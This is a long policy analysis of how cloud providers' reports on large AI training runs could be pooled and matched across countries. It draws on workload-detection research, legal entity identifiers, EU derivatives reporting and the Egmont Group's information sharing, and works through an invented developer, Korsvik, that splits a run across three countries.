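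In an early result from 2022, researchers used the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of technical records from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, to build software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that commercial data centers could match this, because researchers in the field had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could put an innocent customer before a regulator.

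In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari addressed the more useful question of whether a job is training at all. Their software used nine readings that Nvidia's data-center chips provide in normal operation, including power, temperature and memory use, none of which expose the customer's code or data. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, it classified 98.2% correctly. It labeled 98.9% of the training runs correctly and 3.06% of the other jobs wrongly as training. Its accuracy on the hardest disguised jobs was between 43% and 87%.

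None of those experiments used more than eight chips at once, whereas each provider in the example would supply 15,300. Training may be easier to recognize on a cluster that large, because few other jobs need so many linked chips, but this can't be tested with only eight.

A customer renting from a cloud company cannot easily falsify these readings because the company controls the machines, but a developer with its own data center might be able to. Some researchers have therefore measured a chip's power use from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe to record the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200. Their method distinguished training from serving and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on previously unseen models. An improved version detected at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises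 they tried.

Kimpson and colleagues tried to detect training runs from a data center's total power consumption. During training, the chips alternate between calculating and communicating, which takes less power, so the facility's consumption rises and falls in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Their method found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Against the most effective of eight disguises, it still caught at least 87% of runs over a day. That disguise also slowed learning, so in small tests the developer needed 93% to 267% more compute to get the same result.

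These figures come from simulated data centers, and other equipment with a similar cycle also sets off the alarm. The 2026 results suggest that providers could classify most honest customers correctly and make it harder to disguise a training run, but the methods are still untested on clusters of thousands of chips. A provider could report its confidence along with its classification, so that analysts do not treat an uncertain classification as established.

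### How many matches would be innocent?

Ordinary developers also use several providers. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic had partnerships with both Amazon and Google by 2024. A developer may want cheaper chips, more capacity than one company can supply, or servers closer to its users. Finding a customer in reports from two countries is therefore not a sign of wrongdoing.

A calculation with invented figures shows how the number of such matches could grow. Suppose each tenfold cut in the filing threshold brings in ten times as many customers, and 30% of customers appear in reports from two countries. One of the customers is the developer in the example, with its three reports. Suppose also that analysts sometimes lack reliable names and have to link reports by dates, chip types and traffic, and that they wrongly link one in every thousand unrelated pairs.

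| Filing threshold (FLOP) | Customers reported | Innocent customers in two countries | Reports | Pairs of reports to compare | Pairs linked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 78 | 0 |
| 10^25 | 100 | 29 | about 130 | about 8,400 | about 8 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 299 | about 1,300 | about 840,000 | about 840 |

With reliable names, analysts at the 10^25 threshold would find 30 customers who use chips in more than one country, one of whom would be hiding a run. At 10^24 they would find 300, still with only one hidden run. Adding up each customer's use would shorten the longer list considerably, because most of the added customers are small. A customer with two reports of 2 × 10^24, for example, is far below the run threshold of 10^26, which would take more than ten reports below 10^25 to reach. So the lower threshold mainly adds paperwork and exposes more customers'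 records, without adding many investigations.

Without reliable names, the lower threshold would create much more work for analysts, who would have to compare every report with every other. Ten times as many reports make about a hundred times as many pairs, but the split run accounts for three correct pairs at either threshold. There would be fewer than three false links for each correct one at 10^25, and about 280 at 10^24. Better evidence of traffic between sites could reduce the error rate, but the rate would have to fall a hundredfold to cancel out the extra pairs.

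The lowest workable filing threshold therefore depends heavily on how well providers know their customers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify customers' identities. Seferis and Fist assume that every provider checks identities and reports large jobs to a central body, using customer identifiers in place of legal names. Their conclusion that detection is "likely feasible" depends on governments getting providers to do this, and they expect the difficulty to be political.

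Identifying which customers are training models removes only some of the innocent matches. If 900 of the 1,000 customers in the last row only serve models, providers with Rahman and Tajdari's error rate would wrongly mark about 28 of them as training. The rest of the 900 would drop out of the search. But a company that openly trains two different models in two countries would remain, because providers would correctly classify both runs as training. Only further evidence could show that the runs were separate.

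The international body could respond to a match by asking the national authorities to put a few questions to the customer, without accusing it of anything, much as Heim and colleagues want providers to follow up unclear classifications. Twenty-nine such conversations a year would be manageable, but hundreds would need a sizable staff, and companies might reasonably object to explaining their training plans to several governments because of a coincidence in dates.

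### What the reports miss

Matching reports doesn't help when part of the run goes unreported. If the developer in the example does a third of the work in its own data center, and the law does not cover in-house use, the body receives two reports that add up to 8 × 10^25 operations. Heim and colleagues also warn that a developer and a provider with close financial ties may collude on false reports, since both benefit from rapid progress. Their suggestions include random checks, licenses for providers and rules that keep the two sides independent.

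The same gap appears if one of the three countries does not belong to the pool. According to the website Just Security, the US Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%. A pool could therefore cover at most about a quarter of the total without the United States, or about 86% without China. These figures are a year old, and they measure who controls the chips rather than where they are, which can differ because American companies run data centers in many countries.

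Even 86% gives too favorable an impression, because a developer who wants to keep part of a run out of the reports needs only one country outside the pool with enough chips for that part. Heim and colleagues expect that some governments, particularly those that doubt the risks of AI, might use light regulation to attract the business. Like Belfield, they suggest withholding advanced chips from countries that refuse to join, but acknowledge that this could harm the American chip industry.

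Work done after the initial training run is harder to capture. A developer usually improves the model with smaller data sets or by rewarding good answers, and it can do this with another provider. If the later job is below the filing threshold, nobody reports it. Even a provider that files a report does not normally know where the model came from or how much compute had already gone into it. The pool could therefore contain a correct figure for the initial run but little information about the finished model.

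In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concentrate on initial training because its size is sometimes a useful proxy for a model's risk. They think international rules may eventually have to cover later training and everyday use too. Cloud providers would then have to report jobs that a threshold for total compute was designed to exclude.

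Developers may also be able to spread a large run over many sites that are each too small to report, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns. Lowering the reporting threshold would catch some of these runs, but at some point the agency would be collecting records on thousands of ordinary businesses. Other sources of information then become more useful than additional reports.

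### Chip registers, inspections and whistleblowers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors must account for the use of known data centers and make sure that nobody has hidden data centers or scattered collections of chips. Provider reports help with the first task but contribute little to the second, because a company that hides its chips will not file reports about them.

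A register of chips would show how much computing power the reports should cover. Suppose a country's register lists 100,000 H100s, and the available records show how 80,000 were used. On the earlier assumptions, the remaining 20,000 could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and pass 10^26 in less than six months. The authority would know that a large run was possible and roughly how many chips it still had to account for. For this comparison, providers would also have to report the chip-hours they sold to customers below the filing threshold, which they could do as a single total without naming anyone.

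Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than look for secret data centers. Several data centers can work together as one, and hidden ones may be hard to find, but advanced chips pass through a narrow supply chain that governments can monitor. They would locate the chips through owners' declarations, inspections or checks at the factories, and then make sure the chips stay where they are. Smuggling would undermine this method. A late start would too, because every chip sold before the chip register opens has to be traced afterwards. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* therefore proposes that states locate a very large share of existing chips when an agreement takes effect.

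Inspectors could count the chips in a data center and install cameras to show whether anyone moves them. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed inspectors in. Chips that report their own location would reduce the need for visits, but they would first need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, because small sites might work together. That would make the scheme much more intrusive than one confined to the largest cloud companies.

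Inspectors could also restrict how much data leaves a group of chips. Sending answers to users takes little bandwidth, but training across several sites usually takes much more. Scher and Thiergart consider such limits promising because they would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Training methods that need less communication would make the limits less effective.

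Power meters of the kind Kimpson and colleagues describe could supplement these checks. An inspector could attach one to a facility's supply cable without relying on the operator's software. The meters would work only at sites inspectors knew about, and they would need testing in real data centers before anyone based an accusation on their readings.

Whistleblowers can report sites that appear in no register. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields. How well these programs work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A run spread over many sites is more exposed to whistleblowers, since someone has to maintain the equipment at each one. MIRI proposes rewards and legal protection for researchers who report secret operations. Such protection is hardest to guarantee when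 the employer is a government, or a company acting with a government's approval.

National intelligence agencies could also search for hidden clusters, perhaps without the other country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to verify an agency's claimed discoveries. An agency could still use a secret tip to decide which site to ask about, then request the provider's records or an inspection to get evidence that other members could examine.

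## How could one customer be recognised in several countries' reports?

Analysts can add up the parts of a split run only if they can tell that the customers in different reports belong together. They might try to match the customers' names, but an invented example shows how easily that fails. Korsvik, a developer with a holding company in Luxembourg, rents chips in Norway, Japan and Canada, and each provider files a report:

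| Filed in | Customer's name in the report | Relation to Korsvik |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Korsvik A.I. AS | Subsidiary |
| Japan | コルスヴィーク合同会社 | Subsidiary, with its name in Japanese script |
| Canada | Maple Ridge Compute Inc. | Reseller that rents the chips on to another subsidiary, KV Research |

Software could convert the Japanese name into Latin letters, but it would produce something like "Korusuvīku". A search loose enough to match that to Korsvik would also match plenty of unrelated companies. The Canadian report has nothing in common with the other two, and the provider may never have heard of Korsvik because its contract is with the reseller. A pool would need a reporting rule for resellers like the one in the American draft of 2024, but covering domestic resellers as well as foreign ones.

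Company registration numbers and taxpayer numbers avoid the spelling problem, but each country issues its own. Linking reports across borders requires a number that is the same in every country.

### A worldwide number for companies

Financial regulators already have a number that identifies a company across countries, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). The G20 governments asked for it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to work out which companies owed money to which. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators, founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) in Switzerland to run the system. A committee of regulators oversees it, according to GLEIF's *Annual Report 2025*.

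A legal entity identifier (LEI) has 20 letters and digits. The first four identify the organization that issued it, the next fourteen identify the company, and the last two are check digits, which let software catch most typing errors. The company's name, address and parent companies are in a public database. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the issuers, which include Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange.

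About 3.1 million LEIs were active at the end of June 2026, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026). Issuers had fully confirmed the name and address from public sources for 87.9% of all LEIs. Other numbering systems cover far more companies. The commercial D-U-N-S Number covers about 580 million, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. The LEI's smaller coverage matters little here because providers would be reporting only hundreds of customers, perhaps a thousand, and a law could require each of them to obtain an LEI before renting at that scale. Issuers already assign about 92,000 LEIs a quarter.

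Keeping the records current is harder. Companies have to renew their LEI every year so that the issuer can check the data again, and many don't. Only 62% of LEIs were in good standing in June 2026. Renewal rates are low in China and the United States, which control most of the world's AI chips. China had the highest non-renewal rate, at 97.8%. LEI Worldwide, which sells LEI registrations, calculates that about 60% of operating companies' LEIs in the United States have lapsed.

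A lapsed LEI can still link two reports, because the number never passes to another company, but the address and parent company in its record may be out of date. India's central bank ties the LEI to companies' banking obligations, and according to LEI Worldwide, only 15% of LEIs there have lapsed. Cloud providers could create a similar incentive to renew by refusing to start or extend a large rental for a company whose LEI has lapsed.

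The LEI solves the spelling problem in the Korsvik example, but the three subsidiaries would each have their own number. Analysts would need the parent records to connect them. Although 99% of companies with an LEI have answered the questions about parents, GLEIF reports that only 4% named a direct parent that has an LEI itself. Another 4% have a parent without one, 3% say the information is not public, and 89% say they have no parent under the system's definition.

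That definition comes from accounting, where a parent is a company that includes the subsidiary's results in its own consolidated accounts. Many of the 89% are presumably independent businesses with nothing to hide. If Korsvik's holding company consolidates all three subsidiaries, their records should all lead to that company in Luxembourg. But issuers had fully confirmed about half of the links to direct parents with an LEI, and for 43% they had only the company's own statement.

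Anyone can look up a company's LEI and give it as their own. To prevent this, GLEIF has developed a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI. According to GLEIF's *Get a vLEI*, a company that has an LEI first obtains a credential for itself from an approved issuer, then credentials for the people who hold official roles in it. A cloud provider could check the signature on a rental contract to confirm that the signer acts for the company.

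Six issuers joined the vLEI scheme in 2025. A-Team Insight's *Nord vLEI Becomes First European GLEIF Qualified vLEI Issuer* describes the first one based in Europe. The vLEI activity in GLEIF's annual report is mostly partnerships, proof-of-concept projects and hackathons, so a provider pool could accept the vLEI but should not depend on it yet. The vLEI also does not resolve the question of ownership.

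### The people behind the company

Suppose Korsvik's founder owns the three subsidiaries personally rather than through the holding company in Luxembourg. No company would then consolidate their accounts, so each could truthfully report that it has no parent. Analysts would need to know the beneficial owner to find the connection.

EU countries keep registers of beneficial owners under their money-laundering laws, and a 2018 directive opened them to the public. In November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down that provision in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. The court held that letting anybody look up owners' personal details seriously interfered with their privacy and went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, quickly closed their registers to the public. The ruling did not affect access by public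 authorities and banks.

EU rules adopted in 2024 give people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering, access to registers of companies' beneficial owners. Member states had until July 2026 to put this into national law. A business that is about to deal with a company may also qualify if it wants to avoid a connection with money laundering. A cloud provider could perhaps use that route to vet a new customer, but tracing training runs is a different purpose, so a national AI authority or an international body would probably need its own legal right to search the registers.

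From July 2027, an EU regulation will also set a common threshold for who counts as a company's owner, at 25% or more of its shares or voting rights. Anyone who controls the company by other means will count too. If five partners held 20% each, only a partner who controlled the company in some other way would count as an owner.

In the United States, Congress created a confidential register of company owners in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the country. An agency that pools American reports therefore cannot rely on an official ownership record for American customers. Providers would have to identify owners through their own know-your-customer checks, and analysts would still have to compare names, those of owners rather than companies. Including owners' dates of birth and nationalities would help, but it would put more personal data in the reports.

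### What happened when both sides of a trade had to report

Financial regulators have already tried to link reports across companies and borders on a huge scale. In 2009 the G20 agreed that companies should report privately negotiated derivatives to *trade repositories*, central databases that regulators can search. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or an interest rate. Since 2014 the EU has required both sides of a trade to report it. A bank in Paris and a fund in Dublin may report the same trade to different repositories, which then have to find the two reports and compare them.

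*Pairing* establishes that two reports concern the same trade, using only each party's identifier and a trade number. *Matching* then compares the remaining details, such as dates and values.

The first official EU figure, a matching rate of 40%, came out only after the news site Risk.net made a freedom-of-information request, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises the repositories, has since published results regularly:

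| Date | Share of reports that found their partner |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 40% |
| End of 2020 | 53% |
| End of 2021 | about 60% |
| Mid-2024 | about 70% |
| End of 2025 | nearly 90% |

The first two figures come from ESMA's *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2020* (2021) and the third from its *EMIR and SFTR data quality report 2021* (2022). The last two are 100% minus the unpaired shares in ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) (about 30% and 10–12%). ESMA changed its method in between, so the direction is more reliable than the exact size of the improvement.

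Seven years after reporting began, two companies legally required to report the same contract still failed to agree on three fields about 40% of the time. Most of the causes ESMA lists are mundane. The two sides used different trade numbers, or one entered the wrong identifier for the other. Some companies reported too little and others too much. National authorities disagreed about what counted as a derivative. One side might file a thousand reports, one for each trade, while the other filed a single report of the overall position.

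Brexit made missing reports harder to detect, as ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, acknowledged. At the end of 2020, ESMA could see about 3.5 million derivatives for which one side's report seemed to be missing. A year later the figure was 0.5 million, mainly because British companies no longer had to report in the EU and ESMA had stopped expecting reports from them. If a member left a pool of cloud providers' reports, the agency could likewise expect to see fewer gaps because it would be less able to detect them.

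### What the shared trade number changed

Trades had numbers from the start, but the two sides often failed to agree on one. Under the international standard, a *unique trade identifier* has up to 52 characters and begins with the LEI of whoever created it. EU rules that took effect in April 2024 set out an order of precedence for who creates the identifier, and give that company until 10 a.m. UTC on the next working day to pass it to the other side.

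Pairing improved a great deal afterwards. ESMA gives much of the credit to a common file format that the new rules also introduced, but the format can't explain all of the improvement. Companies that report securities loans and similar deals have used the same format since 2020, and about 28% of their reports were still unpaired in late 2025. In well over half, the collateral details did not match.

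Persistent follow-up seems to have helped too. ESMA had 18 national authorities contact 86 companies about 228 problems, and within a year faulty reports had at least halved in 149 cases. Fines played little part. In 2024 the EU's national authorities issued only one fine, of €90,000, for breaches of the derivatives reporting rules. Errors in cross-border trades were the hardest to handle, because nobody could say in advance which side was responsible, and so which country's authority was. ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025) still called reconciliation between repositories "challenging".

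The number of details to compare can also grow quickly. S&P Global's *EMIR REFIT Reconcilable Fields & ESMA Data Quality Report* (2023) gives an increase from 53 to 149 under the 2024 rules. A provider pool could do most of its linking with far fewer details: the customer's LEI, its ultimate parent, the end user behind any reseller, and the dates and amount of use.

### How far the comparison goes

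Errors in identifiers would prevent matching more often for a training run split across three reports than for a derivatives trade with two. Suppose each report independently has the same chance of carrying a usable identifier. A pairing rate of 60% for trades then means that about 77% of reports are usable, since 0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.6. All three reports on a split run would be usable only 46% of the time. With a pairing rate of 89%, that rises to 84%. These estimates are rough, because real errors cluster in particular companies and some derivatives reports are missing altogether.

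A provider pool would have a big advantage over the EU system because it would be much smaller. The EU system covered an average of 35.4 million open positions and 167,000 reporting companies in 2024, according to the webinar slides for ESMA's *2024 Report on Quality and Use of Data* (2025). With the invented figures used earlier, a filing threshold of 10^25 FLOP would produce about 130 reports, few enough for a few analysts to telephone the provider about every missing LEI.

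The agency would have more trouble than a derivatives regulator in noticing that it had missed a link. The law requires two reports of each derivatives trade, so the regulator knows there is a mistake when one has no match. A cloud provider's report is complete by itself. Nothing in the Norwegian report on Korsvik indicates that there should be one from Japan, so the agency could miss links for years without knowing how often it did.

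Having developers report as well, as Trager proposed in Seoul, would partly fix this. Korsvik would list its providers and the compute it bought from each, and the authority would match that list against the providers' filings. The authority could then spot a missing or misspelled report, at least for developers who filed honestly. Companies that concealed a provider would still escape this check unless the provider reported them under an identifier traceable to the group.

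### Should each training run have a number too?

Using LEIs, analysts can at most work out a group's total computing use, which may cover several runs. To tell the runs apart, governments could also give each large run a number. The developer would get the number from its national authority, and all providers would have to include it in their reports on that run. Like the trade identifier, the number could begin with the developer's LEI.

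If Korsvik is honest, it gives all three providers the same run number, and its total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP appears as a single run. A company training two different models would have two numbers, so it would face fewer questions about innocent matches.

If Korsvik were dishonest, it would ask for three run numbers and describe three smaller models. An analyst who added up use by run number would find three runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, each under the run threshold of 10^26, and might look no further, in which case the run numbers would have made evasion easier. It is safer to start by adding up all the computing the group used, and then treat the run numbers as the company's explanation of that total. Investigators can test the explanation against dates, rates of use and traffic between sites.

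Trade numbers are less prone to this problem because the two sides of a trade know about each other and each must report separately. Korsvik's providers may have no contact with each other, so they get the run number only from the customer. They could at least check it against the authority's register before starting a job. If the register recorded these checks, the authority would know that a second provider was involved before either had filed a report.

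The rules would also have to define when a run ends. If a developer could take a new number whenever it moved a partly trained model, it could report any run as several small ones. The number should instead stay with the model, including during any training after the initial run. This would also depend on customers reporting the number honestly.

How much rests on honesty varies from one item to the next:

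| Item in the report | Who supplies it | What someone else can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's LEI | Customer | Public database; a signature, if the customer has a vLEI |
| Parent company | Customer | Consolidated accounts |
| Beneficial owner | Customer | Official registers, where they exist and the authority has access |
| End user behind a reseller | Reseller | Contracts and bills |
| Amount and dates of use | Provider | The developer's own report |
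| Run number | Customer | Whether the number is valid, but hardly whether the jobs belong to one run |

It would be sensible to ask first for the customer's LEI, parent and end user, and to ask for run numbers only when a group's total comes near the run threshold. Most customers would then never have to reveal how many models they were training. Comparing reports in encrypted form would also be much easier with an exact identifier than with names, whose spelling varies.

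## What does the Egmont Group show about sharing between national authorities?

Banks have long reported on their customers in much the way researchers want cloud providers to. They send reports to a national office, the *financial intelligence unit* (FIU), which looks for signs of money laundering or terrorist financing and can share what it finds with FIUs abroad. In 1995, 13 of these units met at the Egmont Palace in Brussels and set up an informal network, the Egmont Group. By July 2025 it had 182 members, according to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*.

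FIUs receive two main kinds of report. A bank files a *suspicion report* when its staff or software flag a customer's behavior as suspicious. It files a *threshold report* when a transaction exceeds a fixed amount, whether or not it looks suspicious. Australian banks, for example, report cash transactions above A$10,000.

Provider reports on large training runs would mostly be threshold reports, although Egan and Heim's scheme was closer to suspicion reporting because it was limited to high-risk customers.

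### How a bank's suspicion reaches another country

Suppose a bank in Oslo notices that a small furniture shop receives large transfers from a company in Japan and sends most of the money on to Canada the same day. The bank files a suspicion report with Norway's FIU. An analyst there checks the shop and its owner against other reports, police files and company records, and can ask the bank questions. If the Japanese company starts to look important, the analyst can ask Japan's FIU about it.

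Under *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a practical guide for analysts from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, the Norwegian unit should assess the case before asking Japan for information. It should conclude that the information would probably help and have reason to expect a useful answer in time. A foreign name in the file is not enough to justify a request. The request should include names, identifying details, transactions, the link to Japan and how soon the unit needs a reply. The guide advises against "fishing expeditions", in which a unit asks broadly in the hope that something will turn up.

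The request travels over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network that the members have run since 1997 and moved to a new version in 2023. Japan's unit searches its records and, where its law allows, collects further information as it would for a Japanese case. It sends back the results and says how Norway may use them. This is usually faster than a formal request under a legal-assistance treaty.

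Norway's unit can also send information to Canada's without being asked. The disclosure needs no reply, and it may alert the Canadians to a customer they had never noticed. But it still depends on someone in Norway thinking the money looks suspicious.

### Rules for using another country's information

Members must follow the Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which the heads of the units last revised in July 2025. The basic rule is reciprocity. Each unit should give the others the widest help its law allows, and it may refuse to help a unit that repeatedly fails to help in return. According to the practical guide, reciprocity depends on whether a unit can obtain similar information and shares it in practice.

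Applied to provider reports, this rule would give governments a reason to start collecting them, because a country with no reports would have nothing to offer. It would do less to attract the United States, which has the least to gain from pooling.

The Principles also limit the grounds for refusing a request. A unit should not refuse because the case involves taxes, because its banks have a duty of secrecy, or because one unit belongs to the police and the other to a ministry. It may refuse because of its own investigation only if helping would interfere with that investigation. It may also refuse if the requesting unit cannot keep the information safe. It has to justify every refusal, so the requesting country at least knows that its request was refused.

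The same duty would make the national-security exceptions Trager had in mind less damaging, because a state would have to admit that it was withholding a record. The duty would not help if the state had never collected the record.

A unit that receives information from a foreign unit may use it only for the purpose for which it was requested or sent. It needs the sending unit's prior consent to pass the information to the police, a ministry or anyone else. However, it can list in its request the authorities it wants to inform, and it may assume that they are acceptable unless the sending unit expressly objects. Valid grounds for objecting include harm to a criminal investigation and a clearly disproportionate effect on the legitimate interests of a person, a company or the sending unit's own state.

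A unit must protect foreign information at least as well as similar domestic information. If the police in its country can search its database directly, it must store foreign records so that the police see only what the sender has agreed to share with them. A compute authority would need the same separation. Otherwise, a Japanese report on Korsvik could reach Norwegian officials whose job is to help Norwegian AI companies compete.

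### What the central office can see

Under the Egmont Group's binding charter, the heads of the units govern by consensus with support from a small secretariat (Egmont Group, 2025). The secretariat runs the Secure Web day to day and keeps it secure. It also prepares the budget, organizes meetings, compiles a census of members and collects information about whether they follow the rules.

The charter's list of the secretariat's tasks does not include receiving or analyzing financial intelligence, which is the job of the national units. The Egmont Group says in its annual report that the secretariat helps manage content in the "open areas" of the Secure Web, which suggests that the rest is for members only. The charter leaves the details to separate internal rules. A network's operator may have some technical means of access to it, so a compute network would need to settle explicitly whether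 its operator can read messages, for instance by encrypting each one so that only the receiving authority can read it.

Egmont therefore has no central collection of the world's suspicion reports for a spy to steal or a government to demand. Without one, though, nobody at the center can notice when units in Norway, Japan and Canada hold reports on the same customer.

### How much crosses the border

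The Egmont Group gives these totals for 2024:

| Reports and exchanges, 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspicion reports received by members | 22,601,956 |
| Threshold reports received by members | 852,208,870 |
| Requests from one member to another | 22,625 |
| Unprompted disclosures to other countries | 106,736 |

The members sent one request for roughly every thousand suspicion reports they received, and one unprompted disclosure for roughly every 210. But a single request can concern more than 50 people or companies, and a disclosure may draw on several reports. The disclosure count also includes disclosures to foreign authorities other than FIUs. Only 139 of the 182 members answered the 2025 round of the annual survey, so the true totals are probably higher.

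A low ratio does not mean that sharing has failed, because many suspicious customers presumably do all their business in one country, and no unit could read every report that the others receive. The totals show that members choose to share only a small part of what they have. They do not include the cross-border cases that members missed, because a link that nobody noticed produces neither a request nor a disclosure.

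The number of requests also appears to have stayed flat as membership grew. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* reports 22,538 exchanges in 2017, when Egmont had 164 members, though that figure may not count quite the same thing.

For a pool of provider reports, the threshold reports are the more worrying ones in the table. They resemble provider reports most closely, and there are about 38 of them for every suspicion report. National units can search them once they have a name, but under the request procedure they are unlikely to send one abroad unless something else has drawn an analyst's attention to the customer.

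### Delays, weak reports and a leak

The Egmont Group's *Enhancing the effectiveness of the AML/CFT mechanism through a horizontal analysis* (2025) reviews official evaluations of 23 mostly European jurisdictions and finds that many FIUs answer requests too slowly. Even in jurisdictions with good ratings, a reply could take several months. Some units had no system for deciding which requests were urgent. Others rarely shared information unless asked, which is hard to reconcile with the 106,736 disclosures unless a few active units send most of them.

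The review also found that poor reports from businesses made analysis harder. Some businesses file reports to protect themselves rather than because they have learned anything useful. Only six of the 23 jurisdictions earned one of the top two ratings for their use of financial intelligence, while 15 did for international cooperation. San Marino alone got the highest rating for cooperation. It replied within days, but needing a foreign unit's consent still delayed some of its domestic investigations.

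These evaluations date from 2015 to 2024, so some of the problems may be gone. The ratings cover the work of police and courts as well as FIUs, and the sample is mostly European, so it is weak evidence about members in Africa or Asia. But slow replies and weak reports come up too often in the review to be the fault of a few badly run offices.

Members differ a good deal in type and powers. Of the 139 units that answered the Egmont Group survey, 102 are administrative offices, 18 belong to law enforcement, two are judicial and the rest are hybrids. Ninety-seven can postpone or suspend a transaction, and 58 can freeze money or other assets. In *Financial intelligence units*, the anti-corruption organization Transparency International studied 20 countries and found gaps in the units' access to data, powers and independence.

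Compute authorities' powers would probably vary just as much. One might have the right to demand a provider's bills and traffic records, while another could only read what the provider had filed. A request to the weaker authority would produce little information, however willing its staff were to help.

Egmont can discipline members, though it mostly does so after the damage is done. In a case involving Colombia's unit, information was disclosed without another member's permission, and the heads of the financial intelligence units confirmed that Colombia's unit had lost access to the Secure Web, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*. In an emergency, the group's chair can also cut off a unit that threatens the network's security. Two other, unnamed units broke some of Egmont's requirements and had to draw up plans to correct this. By February 2026 the responsible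 working group had approved one plan and expected to approve the other soon, according to the Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG/RG Meetings, Arusha, Tanzania* (2026).

Losing access is a serious penalty for a unit that depends on foreign help, but suspending a member cannot undo a leak. If a member of a compute network leaked a report on Korsvik, Korsvik's competitors would learn roughly how large its next model was.

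### Would such a network find Korsvik?

In the invented example, Korsvik uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP in each of Norway, Japan and Canada, and the rules apply to runs above 10^26 FLOP. Norway's authority receives a report about a customer whose use is well below that level. The customer has paid its bills and given its real name, and nothing in the file suggests that it is also using computing power in Japan.

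Under Egmont's rules, the Norwegian authority could hardly send a request. A request must be specific and explain the possible link with the country that receives it. A unit that writes to several countries at once must explain what connects those countries, and it should not use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient. These rules protect members from having to answer many speculative questions, but they would also stop Norway from asking every other country whether it had heard of Korsvik, the question that would expose the split run.

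In money laundering cases, an analyst can often start from one suspicious transaction and follow the money to the next bank. Compute use is harder to trace, so the three authorities would have no reason to contact one another unless data traffic or the customer's own answers suggested a link abroad.

Requests between authorities can also be too slow. If Korsvik trains in all three countries at once for 90 days, its training in Norway passes a filing threshold of 10^25 FLOP on about day 23. Under a 15-day deadline like the one in the American draft of 2024, the report could arrive as late as day 38. Suppose that Norway's authority somehow suspects a link and writes to Japan the same day. Egmont encourages units to send at least a partial or negative reply within 30 business days, or six weeks. A reply at the end of that period would arrive on day 80, ten days before the run ends, and might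 say only that Japan was still looking.

A prompt answer could be worse than a slow one if Korsvik trained in one country after another, for 30 days each. Norway would have its report by about day 23. If Japan's authority searched its files immediately, it would truthfully reply that it had no record of the customer, because the Japanese rental would not begin for another week. Somebody would have to repeat the search, or Japan would have to keep the request open and check later reports against it.

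Norway could avoid the rules on requests by sending out its provider reports unprompted. Egmont encourages such disclosures, although the practical guide advises units to consider what the recipient would find useful. With ten member countries and the 130 reports a year assumed earlier, sending every report to the other nine would take 1,170 messages, about 1% of the unprompted disclosures that Egmont's members made in 2024. Provider reports are few enough to share this way, which would be impractical with 22.6 million suspicion reports.

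But all ten authorities would then hold a copy of the whole collection, and an intelligence service could try to steal it from the least secure one. Sending everything also goes well beyond sharing on request, and is closer to how tax authorities routinely exchange bank-account data.

### Egmont is changing too

FIUs have a similar problem. They "receive reports they cannot match across borders", according to GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the findings of a conference the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC) held in Vilnius in October 2026. Egmont's members share a secure network and a great deal of experience, but they still lack a dependable way to discover that two of them are looking at the same person.

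The group is developing a matching system for the Secure Web. In January 2026 its governing committee reviewed pilot projects and the results of security audits, and a working group approved a project on joint analysis, in which units from two or more countries study a case together. The Egmont Group statement on those meetings does not include the number of matches the pilots found or how many were wrong, so the pilots are evidence that members want such a system but not of how well it works.

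The Egmont Group's next strategic plan "could mandate" more systematic sharing, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. International Adviser's *AMLA consults on new rules for cross-border information exchanges* describes objective criteria, drafted by the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, for deciding when a suspicion report concerns another member state. Software could apply these criteria automatically over FIU.net. The authority wants to rely less on case-by-case judgment because practice differs between countries and causes delays.

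A government designing a compute network in 2027 should probably not copy the request system that FIUs are trying to supplement. It could first use software to search every country's provider reports for the same Legal Entity Identifier or parent company, whether or not anyone suspected the customer. Authorities would then send requests only about the matches. Once Norway knew that a Korsvik company had also filed in Japan, it could write the kind of request that Egmont's rules favor, with a named customer, dates and a clear link.

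### What is worth copying

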